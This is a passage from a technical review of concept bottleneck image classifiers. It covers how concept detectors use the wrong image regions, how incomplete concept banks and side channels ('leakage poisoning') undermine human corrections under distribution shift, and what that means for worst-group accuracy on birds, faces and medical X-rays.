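Six further bottlenecks, trained with graded labels, labels for individual images, or both, reported the new attribute in at most 33% of cases. Bader and colleagues stress that every model did worse than a coin toss. That comparison is weak evidence, because a model that reports almost nothing, as the network-per-concept model did, will fall below 50% whatever it relies on. The independent and joint bottlenecks provide clearer evidence, because they reported the missing attribute more often than the visible one.

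In CBM-Bench (2026), Alshami and colleagues found the same pattern in all six models they tested. The models reported the new attribute in 28% to 34% of cases and the removed one in 39% to 50%. The concept embedding model lost its advantage, reporting them in 33% and 48% of cases.

The models are not simply copying a list of attributes for the species they recognise, since a model that did so perfectly would always predict the removed attribute and never the new one. Some of the errors may also come from the images being synthetic. Bader and colleagues do not report concept scores for unaltered synthetic birds, so they cannot rule this out. It is unlikely to be the whole cause, though, because they chose the 33 species on the basis that an ordinary bird classifier recognised all 20 unaltered synthetic images of each in a trial.

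CLIP and related networks, which supply the concept directions in many post-hoc models, did better but still performed poorly. Each of the six networks had to select one attribute from a group, such as all the crown colours, or "none". They selected the new attribute in 39% to 47% of cases and the removed one in 18% to 27%. Random guessing would select each in about 9% of cases.

SUB shows that concept scores fail under a concept-level shift. It does not measure the accuracy of species labels, and the right label for a blue jay with a yellow crown is debatable.

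### Evidence from the wrong part of the image

A detector can also depend on the wrong place. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, defined a concept's local region as the smallest part of an image that is enough to determine it. A detector respects locality if changes outside that region leave its score alone. One of their tests blacked out either the concept's own region or that of an unrelated concept, and measured the average change in the score:

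| Model and images | Own region hidden | Unrelated region hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck, synthetic shapes | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Ordinary bottleneck, CUB | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Label-free, CUB | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Concept embedding model, CUB | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Ordinary bottleneck, everyday scenes | 0.144 | 0.095 |

On bird images, hiding the part a concept refers to changed the concept's score hardly more than hiding a different part. In one example, the prediction for tail colour stayed the same when the tail was hidden. The average change is small partly because it includes absent concepts. If a bird has no red on its wings, the "red wing" score is already near zero, so covering the wings cannot lower it much.

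The synthetic shapes were independent, so no shape could serve as a clue to another. On these shapes, the ordinary bottleneck passed the masking test. It failed a harsher test, in which an adversarial search outside the local region could change a concept's score by more than 0.9. This failure shows that the detector is vulnerable to attack, but it does not mean that the detector normally relies on the wrong region.

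Raman and colleagues also explain mathematically why correlated concepts can lead to the problem. Suppose a model predicts some concepts perfectly, and s of them are clues to another concept. Each clue occurs in at least a fraction β of images, and when it occurs, it is wrong at most a fraction α of the time. A predictor that uses only the clues can have an error of at most α + (1 − β)^s. With α = 0.02, β = 0.4 and eight clues, that is less than 4%. The second term is an upper limit on the chance that no clue occurs, if the clues occur independently.

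Later tests on birds gave similar results. According to *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026), Huang and colleagues found in 2024 that most concepts in standard bottlenecks had their strongest evidence away from the named part. In 2025, Jeon and colleagues deleted the concept's region and found that label-free scores kept 87% to 90% of their value.

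Saralajew and colleagues trace much of this to CUB's species-level labels, which agree with the annotations of individual photographs only about 82% of the time. A detector that reported exactly what each annotator saw would therefore score about 82%, so the many models that score 95% or more must be guessing from the species.

They then built a model that computes each score from patches of 33 by 33 pixels, so the source of the evidence is known. With species-level labels, the strongest patch lay near the named part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The model was using the head, which is the best clue to the species, to predict concepts about wings and tails. Training on labels for individual photographs changed the figures to 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts. Restricting a detector to small patches therefore does not ensure that it uses a patch near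 the named part.

The exact amount of misplaced evidence is harder to measure in ordinary models, whose scores draw on the whole image. Alshami and colleagues estimated that the share of the evidence inside the named part on CUB was 26% to 40% with one standard method for tracing evidence and 53% to 68% with another.

### Does a wrong name lower accuracy?

The random directions show that a misnamed direction is harmless on source data as long as it predicts the class. Related concepts can even help. When *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (2024) strengthened the link between digits and colours in a set of coloured digits, both concept and label accuracy rose. However, Raman and colleagues argue that misnamed detectors no longer explain the prediction and become less robust to changes elsewhere in the image.

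Whether these detectors are less robust depends on what changes. A "tail colour" detector that responds to the head will still work against a new background, because the bird's head is unchanged. It can fail when heads and tails occur in new combinations, for instance if young birds have the adult head but a different tail. A "webbed feet" detector that responds to water can fail whenever the bird is away from water. Both detectors fail a locality test, but only the one that responds to water would explain a collapse when backgrounds are swapped.

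A large bank of meaningless concepts does not necessarily do worse after a shift than a linear probe, if training finds similar weights for both. But it loses the protection that well-chosen concepts were supposed to provide. Misnamed detectors can also weaken that protection. Bénard and colleagues did not test their detectors separately, but misnamed detectors could be one reason their bird-only concepts did so poorly on swapped backgrounds.

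In the Elements results, new weights were enough to restore accuracy while the concept directions stayed fixed. A head trained on labelled task images reached 100% using frozen detectors learned from dissimilar images. But those weights suit how the detectors actually behave rather than what they are named after, so a user who corrects a score by looking at the picture can still turn a right answer into a wrong one.

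## Concepts missing from the bank

In the Elements experiment, new weights were enough to restore accuracy. With some banks, no weights can restore it, because the head receives only the concept scores. Any head, whether a linear layer or a deep network, gives two images with the same scores the same label. If the images belong to different classes, at least one label must be wrong, and only a new concept can separate them.

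### A bank that holds only "water"

Suppose waterbirds and landbirds are equally common, and the bank has a single detector that outputs +1 if a picture contains water and −1 if it doesn't, without error. A head then only assigns a label to each score. Training on the source data assigns "waterbird" to +1 and "landbird" to −1. The accuracy of this head equals the share of birds on their usual background, and a head with the labels swapped classifies all the other birds correctly.

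| Birds on their usual background | Source head | Reversed head | Best possible head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (source) | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 95% | 95% | 5% | 95% |
| 50% (even mixture) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0% (fully swapped) | 0% | 100% | 100% |

On the source, a head using this bank can classify every bird correctly. On a fully swapped target, the opposite head is perfect, so retraining the head on labelled target images would fix the model. On an even mixture, half the pictures with water show waterbirds and half show landbirds, so no head using this bank can exceed 50% accuracy. Adding a reliable "webbed feet" detector would let one head classify every bird correctly in all four rows.

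Exact ties like these are rare when scores are graded. In a bank of directions, two images tie only if the difference between their embeddings is perpendicular to every direction. Large banks, such as the text-based ones for ImageNet, probably preserve the whole embedding, so they have no ties, and their scores can carry information about a concept that the bank doesn't name. Near-ties are still possible, but a head can separate them only with large weights, which also magnify noise.

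### When is a bank complete?

Yeh and colleagues proposed the usual measure of whether a bank is sufficient. Their completeness score compares the best accuracy anyone can reach from the concept scores with the accuracy of the full model:

η = (A_concepts − A_chance) / (A_model − A_chance)

Yeh and colleagues find A_concepts by training a small network that turns the concept scores back into an embedding, which the original classifier labels. A completeness score of 1 means that the concepts give the same accuracy as the full model, and 0 means that they do no better than guessing. If the full model is always right, the water-only bank scores 1 on the source, 0.9 when 95% of birds are on their usual background, 0 on the even mixture, and 1 again on the fully swapped target.

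For one yes-or-no concept and two classes, *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) shows that nobody has to train a network to find the best accuracy. With the model's answers written as +1 and −1, it is

½ + ½ × Σ |average answer when the concept has value v| × (share of images with value v)

where the sum runs over the two values of the concept. With 95% of birds on their usual background, the average answer is +0.9 for pictures with water and −0.9 for those without, which gives 0.95. The absolute value explains why the swapped target looks as good as the source. The formula measures how strongly water predicts the class and ignores which class it predicts.

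Completeness therefore depends on the dataset as well as the bank, and engineers normally compute it on source images. It also depends on which heads they allow. In an example from Yeh and colleagues, each concept is independently present half the time, and the label depends on whether an odd number of concepts is present. Leaving out just one concept lowers the completeness score from 1 to 0. With two concepts, the full bank is complete by their measure, but a linear head can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly.

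For deployment, a definition of completeness has to cover the source and target datasets together. Choi and colleagues call a concept set complete if some head gives the same distribution of predictions on both, but a head that predicts "landbird" for every input meets this condition. They also explain completeness as having one mapping from concept scores to labels that works in both domains, which is closer to a suitable definition.

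Adding an accuracy condition fixes the definition. A bank is complete, up to an error ε, if a single allowed head reaches an accuracy of at least 1 − ε on both the source and the target. The water-only bank fails this condition for any ε below 0.5, because any head's accuracies on the source and the swapped target add up to 100%, so the lower of the two is at most 50%. The condition is hard to check in practice because it requires labelled target images.

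### Missing names and missing information

A model can be accurate on its source distribution even when its bank lacks every relevant concept, so source accuracy may not reveal the gap. *V2C-CBM* (2025) includes a test on food photographs with a bank drawn from the 10,000 most common English words. Removing all the words that can describe food cut accuracy from 58.6% to 29.7% with one training image per class, but only from 92.8% to 86.3% with all the training images. Given enough examples, a head can evidently identify dishes from the scores of words unrelated to food, much as it can from random directions.

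Source accuracy also stops improving fairly early as the bank grows. On ImageNet, *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* reports a substantial gain from enlarging the bank from 500 to 2,000 concepts, but only marginal gains from there to the full 4,751. Some of the concepts that add little on source images could still matter after a shift, as "webbed feet" does in the water example.

Missing concepts reduce accuracy when the bank is small. Researchers often test this with a reduced version of the CUB bird dataset that keeps 7 of the 28 attribute groups (such as bill shape or breast colour), leaving 22 of the 112 concepts. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) trained a linear head on the recorded attributes, which removes detector errors. It identified every bird with the full bank and 84.9% of birds with the reduced one. The accuracy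 of a bottleneck that predicted each attribute as yes or no fell further, from 69.6% to 47.9%. The missing information accounts for about 15 points of this loss. The other 7 or so probably arise because, with only 22 attributes, there are fewer others to make up for a detector's mistake.

### Side channels

The usual remedy is a side channel, a second path that carries information from the image to the head without passing through the named concepts. Three designs are common:

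- A hybrid model places some unnamed numbers, often 50 to 200, next to the concept scores.
- A residual post-hoc model adds the output of a second classifier, which works directly on the embedding, to that of the concept head.
- A concept embedding model has 16 or 32 numbers for each concept, which leaves room for much besides whether the concept is present.

Researchers call the extra information leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, measured what it buys on the birds and on AwA2, a collection of 50 kinds of animal with 85 concepts. Their reduced animal bank has nine concepts, among them "stripes", "flippers" and "solitary". On clean test images, the accuracies were:

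| Model | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 85 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 71.2% | 71.4% | 89.2% | 89.3% |
| Plain bottleneck | 71.0% | 56.5% | 87.5% | 76.3% |
| Hybrid | 73.7% | 72.1% | 88.2% | 89.4% |
| Post-hoc | 69.0% | 48.9% | 90.3% | 75.8% |
| Post-hoc with side channel | 71.8% | 70.7% | 90.6% | 89.6% |
| Concept embedding model | 76.7% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 90.1% |

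Removing 90 of the 112 bird concepts lowers performance by one or two points with a side channel and by 14 to 20 points without one. The plain bottleneck probably leaks a little information too, since its graded scores can contain information about the species that yes-or-no values can't. That would explain why it does better on the reduced bank than the strict yes-or-no model of Marcou and colleagues.

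A side channel fills only the gaps that cause errors during training. In the water example, water alone predicts every source label, so information about feet wouldn't reduce the training error. The side channel therefore doesn't learn to carry that information, and the model still fails when the backgrounds change.

### Corrections that stop working

A side channel also makes the model harder to correct on shifted images. A person can often see a crest in a grainy photograph that the detector missed, which makes correction an attractive safeguard against noise. In a plain bottleneck, correcting every concept replaces everything the head receives from the image, so the noise can no longer affect the prediction. With a side channel, the head still receives a signal that noise can affect, and nobody can correct that signal because its values don't correspond to named concepts.

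In the cockatoo and egret model, correcting the crest score to 1 and the neck score to 0 gives totals of 2 for "cockatoo" and −0.5 for "egret". Suppose the model also has a side channel that adds 0.5 to "cockatoo" on the clean photograph. If noise makes the side channel add 3 to "egret" instead, the totals become 2 and 2.5, and the model wrongly predicts "egret" even though every concept is correct.

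Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues named this failure leakage poisoning. Besides the birds and animals, they used two other datasets. One consists of photographs of faces, where eight attributes define the class and the bank holds only six of them. The other is CIFAR-10, with 143 concepts that CLIP had labelled. They added salt-and-pepper noise to at most 10% of the colour values in each test image. (An appendix gives 0.1%, probably a misprint, since noise that light could hardly cause such losses.) They then replaced randomly chosen groups of concept predictions with the recorded values. On the birds with all 112 concepts, accuracy before and after correcting every concept was:

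| Model | Clean, uncorrected | Clean, corrected | Noisy, uncorrected | Noisy, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bottleneck | 71.0% | 98.0% | 14.4% | 98.0% |
| Post-hoc | 69.0% | 83.5% | 3.8% | 83.8% |
| Post-hoc with side channel | 71.8% | 88.1% | 4.3% | 50.3% |

The two post-hoc models make the fairest comparison because they differ mainly in the side channel and their detectors are about equally good. After full correction, the model with the side channel scored 4.6 points higher on clean images but 33.5 points lower on noisy ones. Results varied by 7 to 10 points between training runs, too little to explain the gap on noisy images. The pattern was the same under partial correction. With 40% of the groups corrected, the plain bottleneck reached 77.6% on noisy images, while the post-hoc model with a side channel reached 18.7%.

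Before any correction, however, noise ruined all three models, including the two without a side channel. Leakage poisoning is therefore one reason people cannot repair a failure, but these results do not show that it causes the failure.

The simulated corrections are also more accurate and complete than real ones. They come from the list of attributes recorded for the species, so they are never wrong and include features that the noise or the bird's pose hides. Because that list identifies the species uniquely, correcting all 112 attributes nearly gives the model the answer. A person with time to correct only a few attributes would improve the model's predictions much less, even with a plain bottleneck.

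### Turning the side channel down

Noise also makes concept predictions less certain, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues use this as a warning signal. Their model, MixCEM, represents each concept by two vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent". Each vector has a fixed part, which is the same for every image, and a residual part, which the model computes from the image and which serves as the side channel:

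vector = fixed part + (1 − H(p)) × residual part

Here p is the predicted probability that the concept is present, and H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is its entropy, which is 0 when the prediction is certain and 1 when it is an even guess. The residual keeps 92% of its strength at p = 0.99, 12% at p = 0.7, and none at p = 0.5. The model then blends the two vectors in proportion to p. When a person corrects the concept, the model uses only the vector for the right answer.

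Training prepares the model to work without the residuals. One term in the training objective trains it to predict the class from the fixed parts and the true concepts alone, and training also randomly removes some residuals. Afterwards, calibration on held-out source images adjusts the probabilities so that the model is not overconfident. The term for the fixed parts seems to matter a good deal. Giving it a small weight made corrections less effective on both clean and noisy images, whereas a version trained without random removal still responded well to corrections on the reduced bird task.

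MixCEM matched the concept embedding model on clean bird images, scoring 76.5% with the full bank and 74.5% with the reduced one. It was up to about two points behind on the other tasks. Its advantage appeared once people corrected concepts in shifted images. When the researchers shrank test images to a quarter of their size and corrected every concept, MixCEM was up to about 20 points more accurate. They also trained models to judge whether the sum of eleven handwritten digits exceeded a threshold, with only five of the digits named as concepts. They then tested these models on digits from photographs of house numbers. With all five concepts corrected, MixCEM led the concept embedding model by about 31 points on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect ranking scores 100.

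Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues set a minimum standard that a corrected model should do at least as well as a classifier that sees only the corrected concepts. Under noise, MixCEM was the only model with a side channel that usually met this standard. It fell short on CIFAR-10 and briefly on the faces, where the concept labels are unreliable.

Without corrections, MixCEM is still fragile. On the reduced bird bank, 5% noise lowered its accuracy from about 74.5% to 29.7%, and lowered the concept embedding model's from about the same level to 24.1%. Above 10% noise, MixCEM's lead disappeared. The researchers also note that if a shift makes a concept unreadable for people, nobody can correct it, and the side channel may keep doing harm. On reduced banks, even with corrections, accuracy on shifted images does not always return to its level on clean images.

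A changed background is a harder case for this design. In TravelingBirds, the yellow-headed blackbird appears on aircraft carriers in the training images and in saunas in the test images. The detectors may still be confident when a photograph of a bird in a sauna is sharp, and the residuals then stay on and can carry clues about the background. This may be why the plain bottleneck did better than MixCEM on the changed backgrounds with the full bank and no corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute the plain bottleneck's advantage to its concept representations, which are the same for every image and so cannot carry information about the background. But the hybrid model has a side channel and also beat MixCEM there, so this cannot be the full explanation. With the reduced bank, MixCEM was the most accurate model, with or without corrections.

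### Can leakage be harmless?

Researchers still disagree about whether to allow side channels at all. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that real banks are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage will be too inaccurate to use. On the reduced bird bank, a bottleneck with very little leakage reached 47.6% accuracy, and a hybrid model with 500 unnamed numbers reached 73.3%. The hybrid model was trained with a penalty for mistakes made when every concept is correct, and it responded well to corrections. Its head also used the concepts much as the stricter model did. For a typical species, 4.3 of the five largest weights fell on the same concepts in both models, about as many as two training runs of the stricter model share.

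Espinosa Zarlenga calls such leakage benign if the side channel holds all the information about the label that the concepts lack, and if the model's information about a named concept sits in the part that a correction changes. The experiments use unshifted images. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may weaken corrections under distribution shift and treats reliance on spurious clues as a general problem of neural networks. That is a fair point about where the clues come from, but it does not help an operator whose corrections fail on noisy images.

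Even without a shift, the two conditions are not quite enough. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, prove that correcting a concept can do arbitrarily large harm when one condition holds exactly and the other holds as nearly as one likes. Suppose, for example, that the crest detector is wrong in 5% of images, the side channel signals exactly those images, and the head reverses the crest score whenever it receives the signal. The model is then always right. If a person corrects the wrong scores, the signal stays on, so the head reverses the corrected scores and accuracy drops to 95%.

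Verghese and colleagues found that correcting concepts tends to harm predictions more when the bank is less complete. Training for the case where people correct every concept did not reliably prevent this harm when they corrected only some, as they would in practice. Adding a penalty for each individual correction that makes the prediction worse reduced the harm substantially.

Marcou and colleagues change the side channel itself by having the model learn how the unnamed numbers vary together with the concepts. Correcting a concept then also moves the unnamed numbers to values that fit the correction. On the reduced bird bank, their model reached 68.2%, against 64.8% for a concept embedding model. When they enlarged the side channel from 20 numbers to 500 and trained without a penalty like Espinosa Zarlenga's, corrections had almost no effect on accuracy. With the penalty, corrections worked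 at both sizes. This design might limit leakage poisoning, since a correction could partly undo the distortion in the side channel. But the model computes the links between concepts and unnamed numbers from the image, so noise could distort those as well.

Another option is to restrict what the side channel can transmit. In *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026), the side channel can only use the image to choose among a finite set of rules that turn concepts into predictions. The paper argues that this limits leakage, because the side channel can at worst select the wrong rule.

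### Banks that grow

Several recent methods address missing concepts by adding them during training instead of fixing the list beforehand. *Self-Evolving Visual Concept Library using Vision-Language Critics* (2025) revises the list during learning, on the grounds that scientists who enter a new field rarely keep to a static set of concepts. *AnyBottle* (2026) starts with a large pool of candidate concepts and a "teacher", a classifier that uses the same backbone but no concepts. In each round, it finds the images where the bottleneck and the teacher disagree and adds the concept that best explains the bottleneck's failures. The finished model uses few concepts for easy images and more for hard ones. Across six image and two text datasets, it needed fewer concepts than comparable methods and stayed close to the teacher's accuracy.

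Those gains in size and readability do not show whether a growing bank withstands a shift, which depends on the images used to grow it. Suppose *AnyBottle* had chosen "water" first in a source where every bird is on its usual background. The bottleneck and teacher would then agree on every image, so the method would not add "webbed feet". A search on source images can find only the concepts whose absence is detectable in those images. Choi and colleagues instead add concepts after deployment, using unlabelled target images.

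*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes an earlier system, OpenCBM, that lets users add, remove or replace concepts after training by typing words. The system then expresses the classifier in terms of the new list. If the classifier is unchanged from training on the source data, a longer list will describe its reliance on water more fully without reducing it. The paper's own model has no preset bank. It classifies an image from a written caption, then identifies the phrases that determined the label. A caption can mention webbed feet without anyone having listed them, but a text classifier trained on the same source could still learn to rely on the word "lake".

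By contrast, *Tree of Concepts* (2026), which addresses medical data that change over time, fixes the vocabulary so that each concept keeps its meaning for doctors, and updates only the head as the links between concepts and outcomes change. This suits a model whose bank is complete but whose head has outdated weights. With the water-only bank, updating the head would restore full accuracy after a complete swap of backgrounds, but no update could raise accuracy above 50% on an even mixture.

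## Which groups lose accuracy

On an even mixture of backgrounds, the water-only model correctly classifies all the birds on their usual backgrounds and none of the others. Its overall accuracy of 50% does not show this split, so many researchers also report worst-group accuracy, though not all of them define "group" the same way.

### A class, or a class in a context

For Choi and colleagues, a group is a class, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any class. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, treat a class in a particular context as a group, such as landbirds on water. Waterbirds then has four groups. Bénard and colleagues report the same four, and the results for their linear head show how much the definition matters:

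| Class | On land | On water | Both, weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 99.7% | 61.2% | 80.5% |
| Waterbirds | 22.1% | 88.3% | 55.2% |

The worst class scores 55.2% and the worst class in a context 22.1%, for the same model and images.

Worst-class and worst-group accuracy are the same when each class appears in only one context, as in Choi and colleagues' swapped Waterbirds target. Their post-hoc model scored 27.8% on the worst class there. Enouen and Galhotra's post-hoc model, which used a different concept bank, scored 25.8% on the worst of the four groups. The averages were much further apart (32.0% and 63.5%), mainly because only Enouen and Galhotra's test included birds on their usual backgrounds.

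### How an average hides the loss

Suppose a model is 98% accurate on a common group and 32% accurate on a rare one. If the rare group makes up a fraction p of the inputs, the average accuracy in percent is

98 × (1 − p) + 32 × p = 98 − 66p

The average is 94.7% when the rare group is 5% of inputs and 65% when it is half, with no change in the model.

When groups are weighted by their actual sizes, average accuracy can be high even if a model does poorly on a small group. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images in the original Waterbirds dataset show waterbirds on land. Bénard and colleagues' linear model would average 94.8% on a test set with the same group proportions as that training set, but it averages 67.8% when the four groups are weighted equally.

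### Worst-class losses on five datasets

The table compares the change in average accuracy from source to target, in percentage points, with the change for the worst class. All results are for the models before any updating. The arrows show the worst class's accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Measure | Post-hoc | Label-free | Yeh and colleagues' method | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Average | −9.9 | −14.0 | −6.5 | −9.2 |
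| | Worst class | −17.0 (85.6 → 68.6) | −21.1 (90.1 → 69.0) | −12.6 (90.9 → 78.3) | −16.9 (88.2 → 71.4) |
| CIFAR-100 | Average | −14.5 | −16.2 | −11.5 | −11.4 |
| | Worst class | −6.7 (9.5 → 2.8) | −5.8 (12.1 → 6.3) | −20.4 (51.0 → 30.6) | −1.8 (4.3 → 2.5) |
| Waterbirds | Average | −65.8 | −52.6 | −53.8 | −43.3 |
| | Worst class | −68.5 (96.3 → 27.8) | −61.7 (97.0 → 35.3) | −59.5 (98.2 → 38.7) | −50.4 (95.1 → 44.7) |
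| MetaShift | Average | −13.5 | −14.3 | −6.7 | −16.9 |
| | Worst class | −23.1 (96.9 → 73.9) | −21.8 (97.3 → 75.4) | −11.2 (96.0 → 84.8) | −31.3 (96.6 → 65.3) |
| Camelyon17 | Average | +0.6 | −2.4 | −2.0 | +1.6 |
| | Worst class | +1.6 (84.3 → 86.0) | −4.0 (91.2 → 87.2) | −3.2 (96.3 → 93.1) | +0.6 (88.9 → 89.5) |

The class with the lowest accuracy on the target may not have had the lowest accuracy on the source. If it didn't, it started from a higher accuracy than the source's worst class and lost more than the table shows.

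On CIFAR-10, Waterbirds and MetaShift, the worst class lost more accuracy than the average in every model. The worst-class losses on CIFAR-100 look smaller because most of those classes had low accuracy to begin with. The post-hoc model's worst-class accuracy fell from 9.5% to 2.8%, so it lost about seven in ten of its correct answers on that class, compared with about one in five on average.

With only two classes, the better class's accuracy can be calculated from the average and the worst-class accuracy. For the post-hoc model on Waterbirds, the better class scored about 36%, so swapping the backgrounds greatly reduced accuracy on both classes. On MetaShift, the better class still scored about 95%, and most of the accuracy loss was on one animal.

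The tissue slides of Camelyon17 are an exception. The post-hoc model's accuracy improved slightly on its worst class and stayed near 93.5% on the other. The other two bottlenecks lost three to four points on their worst classes. Choi and colleagues do not report which class was worst, which matters to patients because an error on a slide with cancer is a missed tumour, while one on a healthy slide is a false alarm.

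A concept layer does not consistently concentrate the accuracy loss in one class. The post-hoc model's worst class lost 18 points more than the probe's on Waterbirds, but about the same on CIFAR-10 and less on MetaShift.

### Whom each failure hits

Changes in pixels flip a label when they shift the class totals by more than the winner's margin over the runner-up. The cockatoo in the first section won by 2.2, and the noise shifted the difference by 2.4. It would have kept its label with a margin of 3. Similar classes usually have small margins, so they should lose the most accuracy. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that noise flipped almost no labels until they added lookalike classes, which supports this. They did not report which classes flipped, so it is still an inference that the most similar classes, or those that differ only in fine detail, lose the most.

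When the mix of concepts changes, accuracy falls on examples in unusual contexts, as direct measurements on birds with mismatched backgrounds show. Waterbirds on land probably do worst because landbirds make up more than three quarters of the original training images, so the head tends to predict "landbird" when the evidence is weak.

Missing concepts should reduce accuracy for groups whose distinguishing feature is not in the concept bank. Marcou and colleagues provide some evidence for this, though without a shift. Their linear head identified 84.9% of birds from 22 recorded attributes. If all birds of a species share the same list of attributes, the head gets each species either entirely right or entirely wrong, so about 30 of the 200 species would have scored 0%. Extending this result to people or to rare subgroups after a shift is an inference.

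Faulty concept detectors probably reduce accuracy for groups that look different from the people in the training images. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) makes this argument about medicine, where concepts learned from the majority population may be less meaningful for minority patients, but it gives no measurements.

### Deleting the misleading concepts

If a head relies on "lake" and "harbor" to recognise birds, an obvious repair is to delete those concepts. Bénard and colleagues tried this on their model with curves instead of weights, first without retraining and then with it:

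| Model | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on water | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All selected concepts | 99.6% | 89.3% | 58.0% | 34.9% |
| Background deleted | 100.0% | 36.1% | 97.7% | 11.7% |
| Background deleted, then retrained | 98.9% | 82.7% | 68.1% | 41.3% |

Deletion alone raised accuracy by 40 points for landbirds on water but severely reduced it for both groups of waterbirds. Retraining raised accuracy for both mismatched groups, landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, but lowered it by about seven points for waterbirds on water.

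The water and webbed feet example shows how deletion can do this. With scores of +1 and −1, the total was 2 × water + 0.5 × feet. With scores of 1 and 0, the same totals come from 4 × water + 1 × feet − 2.5. Deleting water from the first version leaves 0.5 × feet, which gives every bird the right label. Deleting it from the second leaves feet − 2.5, which is always negative, so the model calls every bird a landbird. It now labels landbirds on water correctly but mislabels waterbirds on water, which it got right before the deletion. Changing the constant to −0.5 would fix this, and retraining can make that kind of change. Bénard and colleagues' scores run from 0 to 1 and contribute nothing at 0, so their deletions probably work like the second version.

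They report that deleting the background concepts left the linear head with 0% accuracy on both mismatched groups and 100% on both matched ones, and they call the result a trivial predictor. But a model that gave every bird the same label would be right about one species group on both backgrounds and wrong about the other. The reported accuracies are what we would see if the model still followed the background perfectly after losing its background concepts, so the columns are probably mixed up.

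Deleting a concept can also make a model fail on a single class. In another of their tests, most training images of beds included cats, while the test images included dogs. Deleting "cat" from the linear model cut its accuracy on beds from 78% to 0%. The other four classes lost no accuracy, so the average fell only from 90.6% to 76.4%. Since the test images of beds had no cats, the "cat" detector probably also responded to dogs, or the deletion upset the balance of the totals, as in the bird example.

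### Retraining with more weight on the exceptions

Ordinary retraining can bring a shortcut back after the concepts behind it are deleted. Enouen and Galhotra had people or a language model mark the suspicious concepts among those a post-hoc model was using. After these concepts were deleted and the model was retrained on Waterbirds, "water" and "bamboo" replaced background words such as "beach" and "forest" among the most important concepts. The concept bank still contained many other background concepts that the head could use.

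Their own method, CBDebug, changes the training data as well. It first records how strongly each training image scores on the deleted concepts. A classifier then learns to tell the real pairings of these scores with class labels from randomly shuffled ones. If η is the estimated probability that an image's pairing is shuffled, the image gets the weight

u = η / (1 − η)

A waterbird on land looks more like a shuffled pairing than a real one, so it gets a large weight. For one participant's choices, the average weight was 7.1 for waterbirds on land and 0.6 for waterbirds on water. After weighting, waterbirds on land make up about 39% of all waterbirds, up from 5%. The method also blends pictures of the deleted concepts into low-weight images to make those concepts less reliable clues to the class.

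The next table gives average and worst-group accuracy when a language model chose the concepts to delete. CelebA consists of photographs of faces. The task is to tell blond from dark hair, and hair color is correlated with sex.

| Treatment | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst | MetaShift, average | MetaShift, worst | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 25.8% | 92.9% | 84.5% | 76.2% | 8.7% |
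| Deletion | 64.6% | 2.5% | 90.5% | 79.6% | 19.9% | 6.5% |
| Deletion and retraining | 69.0% | 38.0% | 92.4% | 83.0% | 79.9% | 22.2% |
| Reweighting only | 80.1% | 61.9% | 92.0% | 84.1% | 73.9% | 53.3% |
| CBDebug | 76.0% | 58.3% | 93.0% | 87.5% | 68.7% | 51.3% |

The pattern on Waterbirds was similar when six graduate students chose the concepts. Worst-group accuracy was 13.9% after deletion, 33.2% after ordinary retraining and 51.9% with CBDebug. The students often disagreed about which concepts to delete, and results varied a lot between runs.

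Deleting concepts was less harmful in PIP-Net, a model whose concepts are typical image patches. There it raised accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group from 71.9% to 74.4%. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that this is because PIP-Net uses about 100 to 200 concepts, while the post-hoc model uses only 10 to 30 and so has fewer left to predict from after deletion.

The concept directions in the post-hoc models stayed fixed, so the recovery of more than 30 points for the worst group on Waterbirds came from the new head weights. But reweighting needs some exceptions in the training data, such as waterbirds on land, because those are the examples it gives more weight to.

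### Patients and other people

There is much less evidence about people than about birds. None of the closest studies tests a frozen bottleneck on both source and target data and reports the drop in accuracy separately for men and women, or for patients of different races.

On CelebA, before any debugging, "male face" was among the concepts that counted most towards a prediction of dark hair, and "female face" was among those that counted most towards blond hair. The worst group, with 8.7% accuracy, was therefore probably blond men. CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy to 51.3% but lowered average accuracy by 7.5 points.

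In medicine, Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, tested models on data where the link between a diagnosis and a patient's traits is reversed. For example, all the positive cases might be men and all the negative cases women in training, with the sexes swapped in the test. Their bottleneck, KnoBo, uses 150 concepts that GPT-4 drew from medical articles, such as "Is there ground-glass opacity?". They trained the concept detectors on separate images with written reports or captions, and used a penalty to push each of the head's weights towards the sign, positive or negative, that a language model predicted. LaBo, an earlier bottleneck, also uses concepts from a language model, but they are chosen for each dataset.

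| Trait that reverses | Linear probe | LaBo | KnoBo |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays: sex | 94.2% → 46.7% | 91.4% → 51.3% | 88.6% → 78.6% |
| X-rays: age | 95.0% → 11.4% | 92.8% → 14.4% | 88.8% → 38.8% |
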